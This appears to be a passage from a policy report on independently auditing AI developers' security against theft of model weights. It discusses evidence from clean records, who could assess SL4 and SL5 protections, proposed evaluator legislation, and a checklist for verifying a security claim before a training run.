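Suppose an assessor thinks a company is equally likely to have strong or weak security. The chance of a theft in a year is 2% with strong security and 20% with weak security, and the company notices 30% of thefts. All these figures are invented. The chance of a year without a known theft is 99.4% with strong security and 94% with weak security. After such a year, the assessor's belief that the security is strong should rise only from 50% to 51%.

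Even if the company noticed every theft, the figure would rise only to 55%, because most weakly protected companies would get through a single year without a theft. A clean record becomes more informative over many years, but the model, the staff and the attackers will have changed by then. An assessor can get better evidence in a week by testing whether the company detects a staged theft.

### Who could check SL4 or SL5

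A good commercial security firm can assess most of SL3. It can employ people with the skills of a criminal group, and the AI company can give them an employee's access for the insider exercises. For SL4, the assessor would have to imitate a leading state, and no private firm can legally use all of a state's methods.

Intelligence and security agencies have the most relevant experience. They could inspect a building for eavesdropping, test equipment against secret attack methods and tell the company which groups are targeting it. But an agency that also spies on other countries may want to keep a useful flaw secret instead of having it fixed, and a foreign customer might not trust its verdict. A joint team from an agency and an independent laboratory would reduce both problems if the laboratory could publish its overall conclusion.

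There is no known working example of SL5 to compare a company with. An assessor could check individual parts, such as the shielding or the one-way links, and look for mathematical proofs of the most important software. These checks would support a company's claim to have built what the draft standard requires, but they wouldn't prove that the result can stop a top-priority operation.

Outsiders with enough access to do such work also become insiders, so they need the same vetting as employees. The company should let them inspect the systems without being able to copy the weights. This is feasible in principle. Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff before METR estimated how quickly the company was improving its models, ABC News reports, though that review was not a security audit. Amodei has since proposed that the law place evaluators with "employee-like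 access" inside AI companies.

The outside reviews that Anthropic already promises are no substitute. Its policy requires reviewers of its risk reports to be experts in testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, which is a different skill from breaking into data centres. About once a year, another outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures. By Anthropic's description, that check does not cover results, so the company could pass it despite a serious weakness in its security.

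A company that pays its own assessor can influence the verdict. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal law that would require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the proposal includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies can't choose the most lenient one. The law would also set security requirements for model weights. It would treat any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident (Anthropic, 2026), whereas California's law does so only if someone is hurt. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may become necessary as the compute needed to train dangerous models falls.

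### A checklist for the invented run

The developer of the invented run claims SL4 security from the first day. An assessor could use these questions to test that claim shortly before launch, and repeat the ones about people, copies and code during the run.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | What would disprove the claim |
|---|---|---|
| What does the claim cover? | A signed statement naming the cluster, the backup sites and the cloud provider | It covers only the developer's offices or the finished model |
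| Which attackers does it exclude? | The confidential list behind the security plan | The list excludes insiders or standard operations by leading states |
| Who can reach the weights? | The live access list, compared with staff and supplier records | One account that nobody can explain |
| Where are the copies? | A search of every disk, compared with the register | One unregistered checkpoint |
| How much can leave? | A test with a dummy model over every connection | More than about 14 megabytes in a day |
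| What code is running? | Attestation from all 28,000 chips | One chip that can't prove what it is running |
| Would anyone notice an insider? | The result of an unannounced exercise | One person could copy the file, or nobody raised the alarm |
| How quickly does the company find faults? | Start, discovery and end times for past incidents | The company recorded only how fast it responded |
| Who did the testing? | The testers' contract, budget and permitted methods | The developer chose the targets or could suppress the result |

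The assessor should reject the claim after a single failure, until the developer has fixed the fault and repeated the test. If the site passes every item but no team with state-level skills has tried to break in, the assessor should certify SL3 and list the SL4 measures as installed but not fully tested. Under the illustrative table, that certification would not be enough to start the run.
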